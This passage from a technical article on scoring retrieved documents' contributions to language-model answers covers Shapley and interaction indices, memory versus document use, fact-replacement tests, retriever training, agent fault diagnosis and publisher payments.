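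The scores themselves resembled those for duplicates, with one useful document high and the other slightly lower.

### Why the document with the final answer gets most of the credit

To see how the utility can produce the uneven scores in the synergy example, suppose the target answer has a log-likelihood of −20 with neither document, −18 with A, −6 with B and −2 with both.

| Order of adding the documents | A adds | B adds |
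|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 16 |
| B, then A | 4 | 14 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 15 |

B gets five times as much credit as A. Nematov and colleagues conclude from scores like these that the methods undervalue A, which the model needs to identify whose salary to report. But the symmetry axiom requires equal Shapley values for two documents that are useless alone and sufficient together. Unequal exact values mean that one document was more useful than the other in prompts that contained only one of them.

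The published example confirms this. Document B names Lyra Vael and gives her salary, and the model's answer copies an 11-word phrase from it. With B alone, the model lacks only the statement that Vael is the most popular actor, and B's description of her as one of the highest earners helps with that too. Neither of the two unhelpful documents printed with the example mentions another actor's pay. B clearly has some value by itself, although Nematov and colleagues intended synergistic documents to have none separately.

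They swapped A and B to check whether position caused the gap between the exact Shapley values. The answer was the same in both orders, so the swap could not have changed the gap, and the check was uninformative.

Even a better-designed question would probably produce uneven scores. In the question about the weather in Suvsambil's capital, one document says it is sunny in Savrak and a distracting one says it is cloudy in Tentak. Without the document that names the capital, the model has to guess between the two cities. An even guess halves the probability of the right answer, which lowers its log-likelihood by only 0.69. With ten equally likely cities, the drop would be 2.3. Removing the salary document would lower the log-likelihood far more, because the model would have to guess a number, a currency and a unit of work.

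A document that only determines which of a few options the model chooses therefore gets a low log-likelihood score, even if the model would often choose wrongly without it. The low score does not mean the document is safe to delete. In the invented example, removing A lowers the log-likelihood by 4, making the answer about 55 times less probable.

### Scoring pairs

The interaction defined earlier, v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅), measures what the separate scores leave out. For the invented salary utilities, it is −2 + 18 + 6 − 20 = 2. Dividing by the total gain of 18 gives 0.11, on a scale where ideal redundancy is −1, complementarity 0 and synergy 1. The pair is much closer to complementarity than to synergy, with B supplying most of the answer.

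The sign of the interaction between two documents is easy to misread. Jain and Vedam took 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had found at least two of the labeled supporting passages. They removed two of these passages, first one at a time and then together, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The answers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell by 0.205 and 0.186 when one passage was removed and by 0.493 when both were. They call this synergy and describe the passages as jointly necessary.

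Removing both passages caused a larger loss than the two single removals combined, which happens when each passage can partly replace the other. If both had been necessary, removing either one would have done as much damage as removing both. The interaction is 0.205 + 0.186 − 0.493 = −0.10, so on average the passages were somewhat redundant. On 13.7% of the questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. Jain and Vedam label these cases "strong complementary", but the cases fit the definition of redundancy, since either passage was enough.

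Their figures also imply that the larger of the two single losses averaged 0.447 per question and the smaller slightly below zero. On a typical question, then, the answer depended almost entirely on one passage, and removing the other made little difference. Uneven pairs like the one in the salary example may be common in real data.

### Pairs in a longer prompt

With more than two documents, the interaction between i and j depends on which others are present. For a set T of other documents, it is

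Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both average this quantity over every possible T. The Shapley index gives each size of T the same total weight, while the Banzhaf index gives every individual T the same weight. Both belong to a family of indices that also covers larger groups. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for estimating these indices from a sample of subsets.

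In the Savrak example, the model needs document 1, which names the capital, and either of two weather reports, documents 2 and 3. The index is then:

| Pair | Interaction without the third document | Interaction with the third document | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The signs correctly show that Document 1 works together with each weather report and that the reports duplicate each other. The Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 don't show either relationship.

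A check that requires fewer measurements looks for interactions only in the full prompt, by removing each document and each pair. For ten documents this takes 56 measurements: the full set, ten single removals and 45 pairs. It corresponds to the middle column of numbers in the table, so it would show that the weather reports are duplicates. It would miss the synergy between document 1 and either report, because removing document 2 does no harm while document 3 remains. The check suits an engineer who wants to know which documents are safe to remove together from the current prompt.

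Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, favour another index, the Faithful Shapley Interaction. It fits the scores for documents and pairs together, so that their sums predict the measured utilities as closely as possible under Shapley weights. In the Savrak example, the pair scores match those in the table and each document gets 1/6. The true utility of document 1 alone is 0. The index predicts 0.17, compared with 0.67 for the linear surrogate without pair scores.

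Once the utilities of all subsets are stored, computing these indices requires no further model calls, and the arithmetic is fast. Kim and Lee's algorithm handles 20 inputs, which have over a million subsets, in less than ten seconds, while measuring the utilities of those subsets would take days.

### Estimating interactions from a sample

The simplest estimate adds a term for each pair of documents to the linear surrogate. For ten documents, the surrogate then has 56 numbers to fit: a baseline, ten document scores and 45 pair scores. The 100 measurements that gave good Shapley estimates earlier would be enough to fit them, though with little room for error. For 100 sentences, there are 4,950 pairs, which makes the approach impractical.

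Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing the pairs. They write the utility as a Fourier transform, which here is a sum of 2ⁿ simple patterns, each belonging to one group of inputs. In language models, a small number of these patterns usually accounts for most of the utility, and they involve few inputs each. SPEX finds them in three steps:

1. Choose which inputs to remove in each run according to an error-correcting code, the kind of code that lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal.
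2. Measure the utilities and decode them to find which groups of inputs have large coefficients.
3. Build a surrogate from those groups and read the interactions from it.

For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. The method fails if many groups of inputs matter at once, and it needs many model calls, about 20,000 for 100 inputs.

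*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needed about a tenth as many calls to produce equally accurate surrogates. It uses the observation that when a large group of inputs has a strong interaction, its smaller subgroups usually have strong coefficients too. The method measures random subsets and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. This standard prediction method adds up many small decision trees and learns such nested structure well. ProxySPEX then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest, about 200 in the paper's tests.

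The assumption suits retrieved documents fairly well. In ideal cases of redundancy and synergy, each document also has an average effect, so the single-document coefficients are large whenever the pair's is. The researchers tested the method with 2 to 8 times n log₂ n measurements, which is 66 to 266 for ten documents and about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 sentences. On four datasets, including HotpotQA, the surrogates predicted unseen utilities 15% to 25% better than a LASSO model without interactions.

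The trees can still mispredict the utility, which makes their interactions wrong too. Thies and colleagues' method, ProxySHAP, corrects for this by computing the fitted trees' interactions exactly, estimating the interactions in the trees' prediction errors from the same measurements, and adding the two. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an extension of Kernel SHAP to interactions. More than half of the datasets were tables, so the advantage may be smaller for text.

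The correction is noisy, and the noise grows with the number of inputs and the size of the groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. It is worth using for ten retrieved documents, but measuring all 1,024 subsets is better if feasible. For hundreds of sentences, using the trees alone is safer.

### Averaging over document orders

The order of the documents can change an answer's content as well as its wording. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models five documents, one of which contained the answer, and tried all 120 orders. The answers varied even when the document containing the answer came first. Training on the results raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on three question sets from 46% to at least 52%, so developers can reduce the problem. The researchers say that generating an answer for every order takes too much computation for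 regular use.

One way to remove order from the scores is to give the model a single document at a time. Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting RAG Retrievers*, do this because they consider removal-based scores biased by document order. They measure the log-likelihood of a reference answer with each passage alone and convert the results into shares that add up to 1. This makes the problem with synergy worse. For the invented salary utilities, the conversion gives document B more than 99.99% of the credit. (They also measure interactions, between search methods instead of documents, but with the opposite sign: positive means redundancy.)

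Another way is to average over document orders, as described earlier, which gives identical texts equal scores. With five documents, trying every order takes 326 different prompts, compared with 32 for a single order. But if the target answer stays fixed, the Blimpton duplicates would still get unequal scores, because that answer would contain the wording of whichever document originally came first.

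Removing that difference requires a new target answer for each document order. The procedure is to shuffle the documents, generate an answer, score the documents against it in that order, and average each document's scores over several shuffles. The two Blimpton documents should then get similar scores. With five documents, ten shuffles take 320 utility measurements and ten new answers.

Scores averaged over random document orders show which documents tend to shape the system's answers, which is useful for deciding what to keep in a collection. They do not show what shaped the particular answer a user received. If that answer copied document A, an investigation of it should keep the original order and text. Averages are also hard to interpret when the model states different facts under different orders, because they mix the sources of right and wrong answers. In that case it is better to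 group the orders by the model's answer and average within each group.

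## When the model already knows the answer

If a model learned a fact in training, removing the document that states it barely changes the answer's probability. Suppose the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with a page that names Germany's capital and 0.97 without it. The page's leave-one-out score is 0.02, compared with 2.72 for the page on Blimpton's greeting. An irrelevant page about German rivers would also score close to zero. A low score can therefore mean either that a document is irrelevant or that its content is part of the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from training alone.

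When a document repeats what the model already knows, the model's memory acts like a duplicate of it that is present in every prompt. The document therefore adds nothing to any subset of the retrieved documents, so its leave-one-out score, Shapley value and Banzhaf value are all zero. Two ordinary duplicates would each get half the credit under the Shapley value, because some subsets contain only one of them.

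The model's prior knowledge also changes the scores of other documents. In the Savrak example, the document naming Suvsambil's capital has a Shapley value of 2/3 and each of the two weather reports has 1/6. If the model already knew the capital, the first document would get 0 and each weather report would get 1/2, even though the documents' text would be the same.

Models often already know the answer. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Without documents, they correctly answered 25% to 36% of the questions in Natural Questions and 59% to 76% of those in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. On Natural Questions and a set of web searches, only about half of the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some of the others failed to do so because the model couldn't use them,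 not because it already knew the answer.

### Training a model on half of the evidence

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller studied the problem in 2026 by controlling part of what the model knew. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, their example is a passage stating that df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. A model that knows this from training may give the passage a low score. A system that discards low-scoring text would lose the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

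The experiment used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and two collections of documents. Three open models were trained further on one collection but not the other. For each question, three relevant passages from each collection were shuffled together, and GPT-4o joined the six into one continuous text while keeping track of where each came from. When the models answered without any documents, the extra training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

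The study compared four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TokenShapley compares the model's internal states for the answer with those for each part of the context. After the extra training, scores from the other three methods fell, as one would expect if the model relied more on memory and less on the documents. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

The rankings changed too. Trinh and colleagues compared the rankings from before and after training using rank-biased overlap, a measure from 0 to 1 that here puts half its weight on whether the top segment is the same. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random rankings of six segments would average about 0.33, so the lowest scores are close to chance.

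The extra knowledge may not explain all of this change. The study did not include a control that trained the models on unrelated text, so it does not show how much any further training would change the rankings. The models also answered many questions differently after training. If each model's own answer was the target, we should expect the rankings to differ when the answers do.

The researchers then tested whether the scores could show which segments came from the training collection. They classified a segment as known if its score was low and new if it was high. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for instance, a segment counted as new if it received at least a sixth of the total positive score. Half the segments were known, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best method was right 52% of the time, and changing the threshold didn't help.

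That result is weaker evidence about the methods than it seems. The test used only questions that the trained model answered correctly without documents and the original model got wrong. On those questions the trained model needed none of the six segments, so removing a new one should matter about as little as removing a known one. "New" also means only that a segment was absent from the extra training. The original models' accuracy without documents was well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they probably knew some of the "new" material already.

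### Why the usual tests miss the problem

The two common tests of attribution scores, the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score, both remove text. When the model can answer correctly without the supporting document, removing that document has little effect, so a method that gives it a low score passes both tests.

Trinh and colleagues also confirmed the bias described earlier, that each test favors methods using the same kind of removal. ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score in all fifteen combinations of three models and five datasets, and TokenShapley had the lowest.

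As an alternative, they measured how the highest-ranked segments affected the accuracy of the original models, which had not had the extra training. They checked how much of the gain from the full context remained when the model was given only those segments, and how much was lost when those segments were removed. TracLLM did best in seven of nine comparisons. On Qwen3-8B, its top segment alone recovered 86% of the gain, and removing that segment eliminated 44% of it.

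This test measures accuracy instead of likelihood, but it still removes text, so it is only partly independent of the methods it evaluates. Some of its results may also rest on very few questions. For three of the four methods, every figure for Llama-3-8B is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests the context added only about eight correct answers.

The circularity is harmless if the goal is to predict the effect of removing documents. But a high score on either common test is no evidence that a method finds all the documents that support an answer or can tell whether the model answered from memory. Testing for these abilities requires an intervention other than removal.

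### Replacing a fact and asking again

Abbas and colleagues changed the documents instead of removing them. They looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false value and asked the question again. An answer with the false value came from the documents, and one with the original value came from the model's memory. They excluded cases where the number also appeared in the question or where the new answer contained neither value.

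In one case, the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* was changed to 1952 in every passage. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977, the correct year, and cited three of the passages. In another, the date of the first iPhone was changed to 1967, and the model repeated the false date.

The table shows the results for 800 questions per model, each with five retrieved passages.

| Model | Claims with a clear result | Share from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Document claims with a citation |
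|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

They next asked whether attribution scores could separate memory claims from document claims without editing anything. They report AUROC (the AUC used earlier), which here is the chance that a method rates a random memory claim as more likely to come from memory than a random document claim. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For leave-one-out, a smaller fall in likelihood counts as a sign of memory.

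| What the method measures | AUROC across six models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Change at the disputed number when all documents are removed | 0.70–0.88 | 0.79 |
| Change over the whole sentence when all documents are removed | 0.60–0.73 | 0.67 |
| Largest leave-one-out score of any passage | 0.54–0.67 | 0.61 |
| Whether any passage logically supports the claim | 0.45–0.55 | 0.51 |

ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, had an AUROC of 0.51. Leave-one-out had 0.54 on the same claims.

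Redundancy probably explains part of leave-one-out's weakness. When several passages repeat a date, each gets a low score whether the model's answer came from the passages or from its training. Removing all the documents at once avoids this problem. Measuring only the disputed number also helps, because the other eleven tokens in a twelve-token sentence mostly add noise.

The best method in the table compares the model's uncertainty about the number with and without the documents. Nearly all of its information comes from the run without documents. With the documents in the prompt, the number's probability separated the two groups no better than chance on five of the six models. The passage makes the model confident about the number whether it remembered the date or just read it.

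Even an AUROC of 0.79 is too low for flagging individual claims. A detector at that level might catch 70% of memory claims while wrongly flagging 25% of document claims. If 8% of 1,000 claims come from memory, it would flag 56 of them along with 230 document claims, so only about one flag in five would be correct. A working system must also find which number to check. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in the answer and took the most suspicious, the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

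### What a replaced fact can and cannot show

The measured share of memory claims depends on how believable the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6% when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, 8.2% at their usual distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, so the smallest change gives the most useful estimate.

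When the researchers first edited the passages, they overlooked the titles, so the model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting the titles cut the share for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Larger models may also detect the edit. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value but flagged the source as looking wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these cases as document claims, and leaving them out would raise the model's share of memory claims from 13.3% to 20%. The method also covers only answers that contain a suitable number, which are about 70% of the answers in the main dataset but only 16.5% in a set of longer explanations.

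A more basic objection is that the edit creates a conflict that is rare in ordinary retrieval. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, argue that such tests confuse where an answer comes from with how a model resolves a contradiction. A model that still answers 1977 when the edited passages say 1952 might have taken 1977 from the original passages before the edit. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, argue instead that only a contradiction can separate following a document from happening to agree with it. They are right that the answers alone can't separate the two when memory and document agree. That makes the edit the best available test of behavior, but it still doesn't show what happened in the original run.

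Looking inside the model could help in principle. Brink and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal states of three open models. In each training example, the model either knew a name that was missing from the passage or read a name it could not recall beforehand. The classifiers distinguished these two cases with a macro-F1 of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The training examples did not include the hard case, in which both the passage and the model's memory contain the answer.

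In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal states with and without a passage. They could often tell whether the passage had probably been in the training data, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95. They state that the comparison does not show which source the model used for a particular answer.

### Whether a low score is a mistake

Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated the complaint that ContextCite gives low scores to supporting documents when the model already knows the answer. They write that when a model answers from its training, attribution should point to no part of the context, and they call the low scores unintuitive rather than wrong. A score near zero is correct if the question is whether the answer would have changed without the document.

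Trinh and colleagues instead want a segment that supports the right answer to score highly whether or not the model already knows its content, and they expect its rank to stay the same after training. In Worledge and colleagues' terms, this is a property of corroborative attribution, which doesn't depend on the model. Contributive scores should change when the model changes, so much of the reported failure comes from testing contributive methods for a corroborative property.

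However, a score near zero shows only that the model could do without the document, which doesn't prove that it answered from memory. Abbas and colleagues examined 425 claims by Qwen2.5-7B and found that the model could produce the number without documents in 220 of them. In 191 of those 220, it still adopted the false value from the edited passages.

The best detector's AUROC fell to 0.65 on the 220 claims that the model already knew. The detector was therefore mostly measuring whether the model knew the number, not whether the model had used that knowledge.

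Reading an influence score together with a support rating, such as the ones MaxShapley uses, removes some of the ambiguity:

| Effect of removing the document | Does it support the claim? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall | Yes | The model needed this document for the claim |
| Large fall | No | The model misread the document or took wording from it |
| Little change | Yes | The model's memory or another document also supplies the fact |
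| Little change | No | The document is irrelevant to the claim |

### Three checks

The simplest check is to report v(∅), the utility without documents, next to v(D). When a supporting document has a low score, a large gap between the two values suggests that another retrieved document contains the same fact, and a small gap suggests that the model already knew it. Both values should cover only the tokens that state the fact, because over a long answer v(∅) can be very low simply because the model would have worded the answer differently. It is also best to use the first place where the answer states the fact, because teacher forcing supplies the earlier text, which would make any repetition easy to predict.

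A second check is to ask the model the question without documents. One failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, since recall depends on the wording of the prompt. Brink and colleagues used three prompt formats and counted a fact as known if the model produced it with any of them. One can then report attribution results on a test set separately for known and unknown answers. But the two groups may also differ in difficulty. *MemoReason* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier tests that compared real questions with unrelated invented ones, and argues for matched versions of the same question.

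The third check, replacing a fact, takes more work but tests the model's behavior directly:

1. Choose a fact that appears in the answer and the documents but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a believable alternative of the same type. Automatic replacement can go wrong here: Ju and colleagues list "Amritsar, Illinois" among their results.
3. Change every occurrence, including those in titles, and search the edited text for the original. In another of their printed examples, the sentence that should name Sri Lanka still says "Maldives".
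4. Ask the question without documents to confirm that the model doesn't produce the new value by itself. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses this check and expects accuracy near zero when it counts only the substituted answer as correct.
5. Ask again with the edited documents.

If the answer contains the new value, the documents can determine that claim, even if each had a leave-one-out score near zero. Giving each of several duplicates a different false value and checking which value appears in the answer shows which document the model follows when they disagree. It may have relied on a different one when they all agreed.

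## Using the scores to improve retrieval, find faults and pay publishers

Training a search component only requires scores that separate useful passages from useless ones. Paying publishers requires more accurate scores, because the scores determine how much each publisher receives. They must also stay accurate when publishers try to raise their share.

### Training a retriever on measured utility

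A retriever, the component that fetches documents, usually ranks passages by their similarity to the question, which can miss useful ones. One HotpotQA question is about who wrote the 1996 American historical drama in which William Preston appeared. The passage about the film has little in common with the question, and BGE, a standard retriever, ranked it eighth. After Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained BGE on attribution scores in *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, the passage rose to third. Their system gives the model the top three passages, so the prompt now included the one about the film.

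The training method, SCARLet, has five steps:

1. Collect ten related Wikipedia passages.
2. Have GPT-4o write questions and reference answers from these passages for six tasks, including question answering, fact-checking and dialogue.
3. Remove random subsets of the passages, add up the logits of the reference answer's tokens for each subset, and fit a linear surrogate to get the passages' scores.
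4. Sort the scores into three clusters. Use the passages in the top cluster as good examples and those in the bottom cluster as bad ones, and discard the rest.
5. Train the retriever to rank the good examples above the bad ones.

All six tasks share the same passages because otherwise the retriever might learn each task's usual topics instead of what makes a passage useful for that task. Because of step 4, an inaccurate score affects the training only if it moves a passage into another cluster. The utility uses the reference answer, so the scores measure how much a passage helps the model answer correctly.

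The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the ten test sets, before and after training BGE.

| Test set | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Qwen2.5-3B, before | Qwen2.5-3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 39.6 | 41.1 |
| Natural Questions | 47.5 | 49.2 | 46.8 | 44.9 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 83.5 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 74.3 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 83.3 | 82.2 | 70.6 | 62.3 |
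| Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | 44.9 | 46.1 | 30.2 | 33.0 |

Results improved on eight of the ten sets with Llama and seven with Qwen. Contriever, a weaker retriever, improved on all ten with both models. Each test used 1,000 questions, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Qwen scored 40.4% on Climate-FEVER with no documents, a problem that better ranking can't fix if the system always supplies three passages.

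It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the attribution scores. Xu and colleagues compared SCARLet with RePlug, which scores each passage separately and so ignores interactions between passages. When both methods were used to train Contriever, SCARLet did better in 15 of 20 comparisons. But the two methods also used different training data, and no experiment changed only the scoring. The trained retrievers also got worse at finding code. On CodeSearchNet, Contriever's ranking score fell from 36.7 to 24.8, perhaps because the training data included no code tasks.

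A retriever of this kind also can't learn to avoid duplicates, because it compares each passage with the question separately. If two passages that state the same fact both count as good examples, it will tend to fetch both and use two of the three places for the same information, so removing duplicates has to be a separate step.

### Comparing the retriever's ranking with the model's use

Scores can also show where an existing retriever and model disagree. Randl and colleagues fetched ten documents for each of 400 questions and estimated how much each document influenced the answer. They then counted how often the retriever's top document was outside the model's three most influential. These are the percentages for DRAGON, one of their two retrievers:

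| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (single facts) | 77.5 | 72.0 | 40.5 |
| TREC CAsT (conversations) | 40.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 |
| QAMPARI (several answers each) | 23.0 | 16.0 | 41.0 |

The second retriever gave similar results. A random ranking of ten documents would leave any given one outside the top three 70% of the time, so on PopQA the retriever's first choice was no more likely than any other document to be influential for Llama or Qwen. This may be partly because the models already knew some facts or several documents repeated them, which would make the documents' scores low, and the order of low scores means little.

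Randl and colleagues call these cases "wasted retrieval". They call the reverse "noise distraction", in which the model's most influential document is one the retriever ranked low. This happened on 15% to 83% of questions. Both names are accurate only if the retriever was right, and a model that relies on the seventh-ranked document may have found the answer there.

A proposed score called WARG measures the agreement for a whole question. A document counts as used if its share of the positive influence is more than 1.5 times an equal share, so more than 15% when there are ten documents. WARG is the retriever's average score for the used documents minus its average for the others, divided by the largest difference possible for that number of used documents. Suppose the retriever scores ten documents from 10 down to 1, and the model uses the ones scored 10 and 7. The averages are 8.5 and 4.75,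 a difference of 3.75. The largest possible difference is 5, which occurs when the model uses the top two documents and the averages are 9.5 and 4.5. WARG is therefore 3.75/5, or 0.75.

Among answers that contained a correct response, high WARG scores outnumbered low ones by more than two to one on PopQA and four to one on QAMPARI. An easy question could produce both a good ranking and a correct answer, so this doesn't show that better agreement would make answers more accurate.

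Influence was also concentrated in a few high-scoring documents, with the rest scoring near the bottom, so a developer could try fetching fewer documents. To test this, the developer should remove all the low-scoring documents together, in case some are duplicates.

### Testing a suspected source

When an answer is wrong, the document responsible only has to rank near the top, because an engineer can test each high-scoring document directly, starting by removing the highest-scored one and asking the question again. The new answer is better evidence than the score. For example, if removing a document lowers the probability of a wrong date from 0.99 to 0.60, its leave-one-out score is 0.50, but the model will usually still give the wrong date.

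If the error persists, the engineer can remove more documents in order of their scores, much as TracLLM does, until it disappears. An error that remains with no documents can come from the model's training. If the error disappears after one removal, the engineer can check the result by putting that document back and removing another of similar length, because some answers change after almost any edit. When the model samples its words at random, one answer with the document and one without are too few, and ten of each would be more informative.

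A successful test shows that the document contributed to the error, but the model may have misread the document. Someone still has to read it to decide whether to correct the document or change the system.

### Agents that search repeatedly

These tests assume that the other documents stay the same when one is removed. That assumption fails for an agent, a system in which the model chooses its next search based on what it has read. Suppose an agent has to find the weather in the capital of Suvsambil. Its first search returns a page that names Savrak as the capital, so it searches for the weather in Savrak and reads that it is sunny. If the page had named Tentak instead, the agent would have searched for the weather there and read that it is cloudy.

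Deleting the first page from the finished record would barely change the answer's likelihood, because the search for Savrak's weather and its result would still be there. The page would score near zero even though it determined which city the agent looked up. Rerunning the agent from the first search would capture this effect, but the later searches might return documents not in the original set, so there would no longer be a fixed set D whose subsets all have a utility.

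One way to define the scores properly is to make publishers the players and let v(S) be the utility when the agent can search only the pages of publishers in S. Each measurement of v(S) then requires a complete run of the agent, including its searches. The search engine will replace an excluded page with the next best one, so a publisher's score depends on how good the alternatives are.

In *When Failures Propagate* (August 2026), Pothuru, Setty and Vidra present a benchmark that tests whether diagnostic methods can identify which search went wrong in a failed run. They damage the results of one search and let the agent continue from there. If the final answer is wrong, each method has to name the damaged search.

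One test changed a single fact in otherwise relevant documents. The table shows results for 51 failed runs in which the damage was at the second search.

| Method | Share of runs diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|
| Find the first search whose results contain too few words of the correct answer | 0.00 |
| Have a language model read the record and judge | 0.49 |
| Repair one search, keep the other results fixed, and answer again | 0.59 |
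| Repair one search and let the agent continue from there | 0.14 |

The difference between 0.49 and 0.59 could be chance. The low figure for the last method is surprising, because letting the agent continue reproduces how a fault spreads. The order of testing may explain it, since the method starts with the earliest search, and continuing from there probably replaces the damaged second search too. If the answer is then correct, the method attributes the fault to the first search. Working backward from the last search might avoid this.

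The researchers also tested the methods on more obvious damage, such as empty, irrelevant or outdated results, using questions that needed three searches. The word-matching method correctly located 91% of faults at the first search but none at the second or third, because it named the first search in 96% of all failures. The language-model judge and the repair method with fixed results found 25% to 48% of the later faults, while random guessing would find about a third.

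All these methods had access to the correct answer, which someone investigating a live system may not have. None of them scores documents, so the benchmark doesn't show how well Shapley values or leave-one-out scores would work for agents.

### What Google pays for

The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* revealed in September 2026 the size of a Google program that pays websites for their contribution to AI answers. The program, called the AI contribution pilot, covers the Gemini app and two search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, quotes the reported sums:

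| Publisher | Reported earnings |
|---|---|
| One that joined early | More than $1 million a year |
| One that joined a few months earlier | About $50,000 to $60,000 so far |
| Smaller sites | Less than $1,000 over several months |

For several small and midsize sites, the payments were less than 0.1% of advertising revenue. Schwartz's headline applies that figure to all 100 publishers, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* that it describes only the bottom of the range. Rijo also notes that niche sites with loyal readers, such as anime and gaming sites, tend to earn more.

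Google has published little about how it measures contribution. In its help document, reproduced in Schwartz's *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (2026), Google promises to pay a site when its content "contributes significantly" to creating a response. Content that only confirms facts, or that Google links to after creating the response, does not qualify. Google therefore intends to pay for contributive attribution, not corroboration. Erickson, in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, adds that the content should improve the freshness and factuality of responses, which sounds more like a measure of quality than of contribution. None of these sources gives a formula or mentions Shapley values or ablation.

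This secrecy is one of the publishers' main complaints. Some told The Information that they had no idea how Google calculates the payments, which change from month to month without explanation. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that participants see a monthly total but no details of the calculation. One person quoted in the article calls it "quite black box", and critics call the program a "legal fig leaf". Google describes the program as an early pilot for learning how best to reward good content.

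Several larger publishers have stayed out, hoping for a better offer. Their bargaining power depends on how easily Google can replace them. Google tells site owners that similar content from other sites may still appear in its AI search features if they exclude their own pages. A publisher whose facts are available elsewhere therefore has a leave-one-out score near zero, and Google loses little if that publisher withdraws. Its Shapley value could still be substantial, so Shapley-based payment would give such publishers more than they could get by threatening to leave.

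### How publishers could raise their Shapley shares

Suppose publishers A and B each have a page stating the same fact, worth 1, so each gets 1/2. If A publishes a copy and the system retrieves all three pages, A gets 2/3. With m pages against B's one, A gets m/(m + 1). B can restore the even split by copying its own page as many times, but this leaves the web with more duplicates.

The gain is larger when the prompt has room for only a few documents. If the system retrieves only two pages and both are A's, B gets nothing. Removing duplicates before choosing the documents is therefore as important as correcting the scores afterward.

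Copying a page can raise its publisher's share when the page competes with equivalents, but it can lower that share when other pages depend on the page. In the Savrak example, the page naming the capital gets 2/3 and each of two weather reports gets 1/6. If the publisher of the capital page adds a copy and the system retrieves both, the two copies together get only 1/2, because neither is indispensable. If a weather publisher does the same instead, its two pages get 1/12 each, so its total stays at 1/6.

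Changing the scoring rule can remove the incentive in the simple case:

| Rule | A and B before copying | A and B after A adds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value for each page | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| Banzhaf value for each page | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.25 |
| Shapley value reduced for similarity | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.17 and 0.08 |
| Shapley value for each publisher | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

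With Banzhaf values, A gains nothing, but B loses half its income and a quarter of the money goes unpaid. Scaling the scores up to pay out all the money would again give A 2/3 of it.

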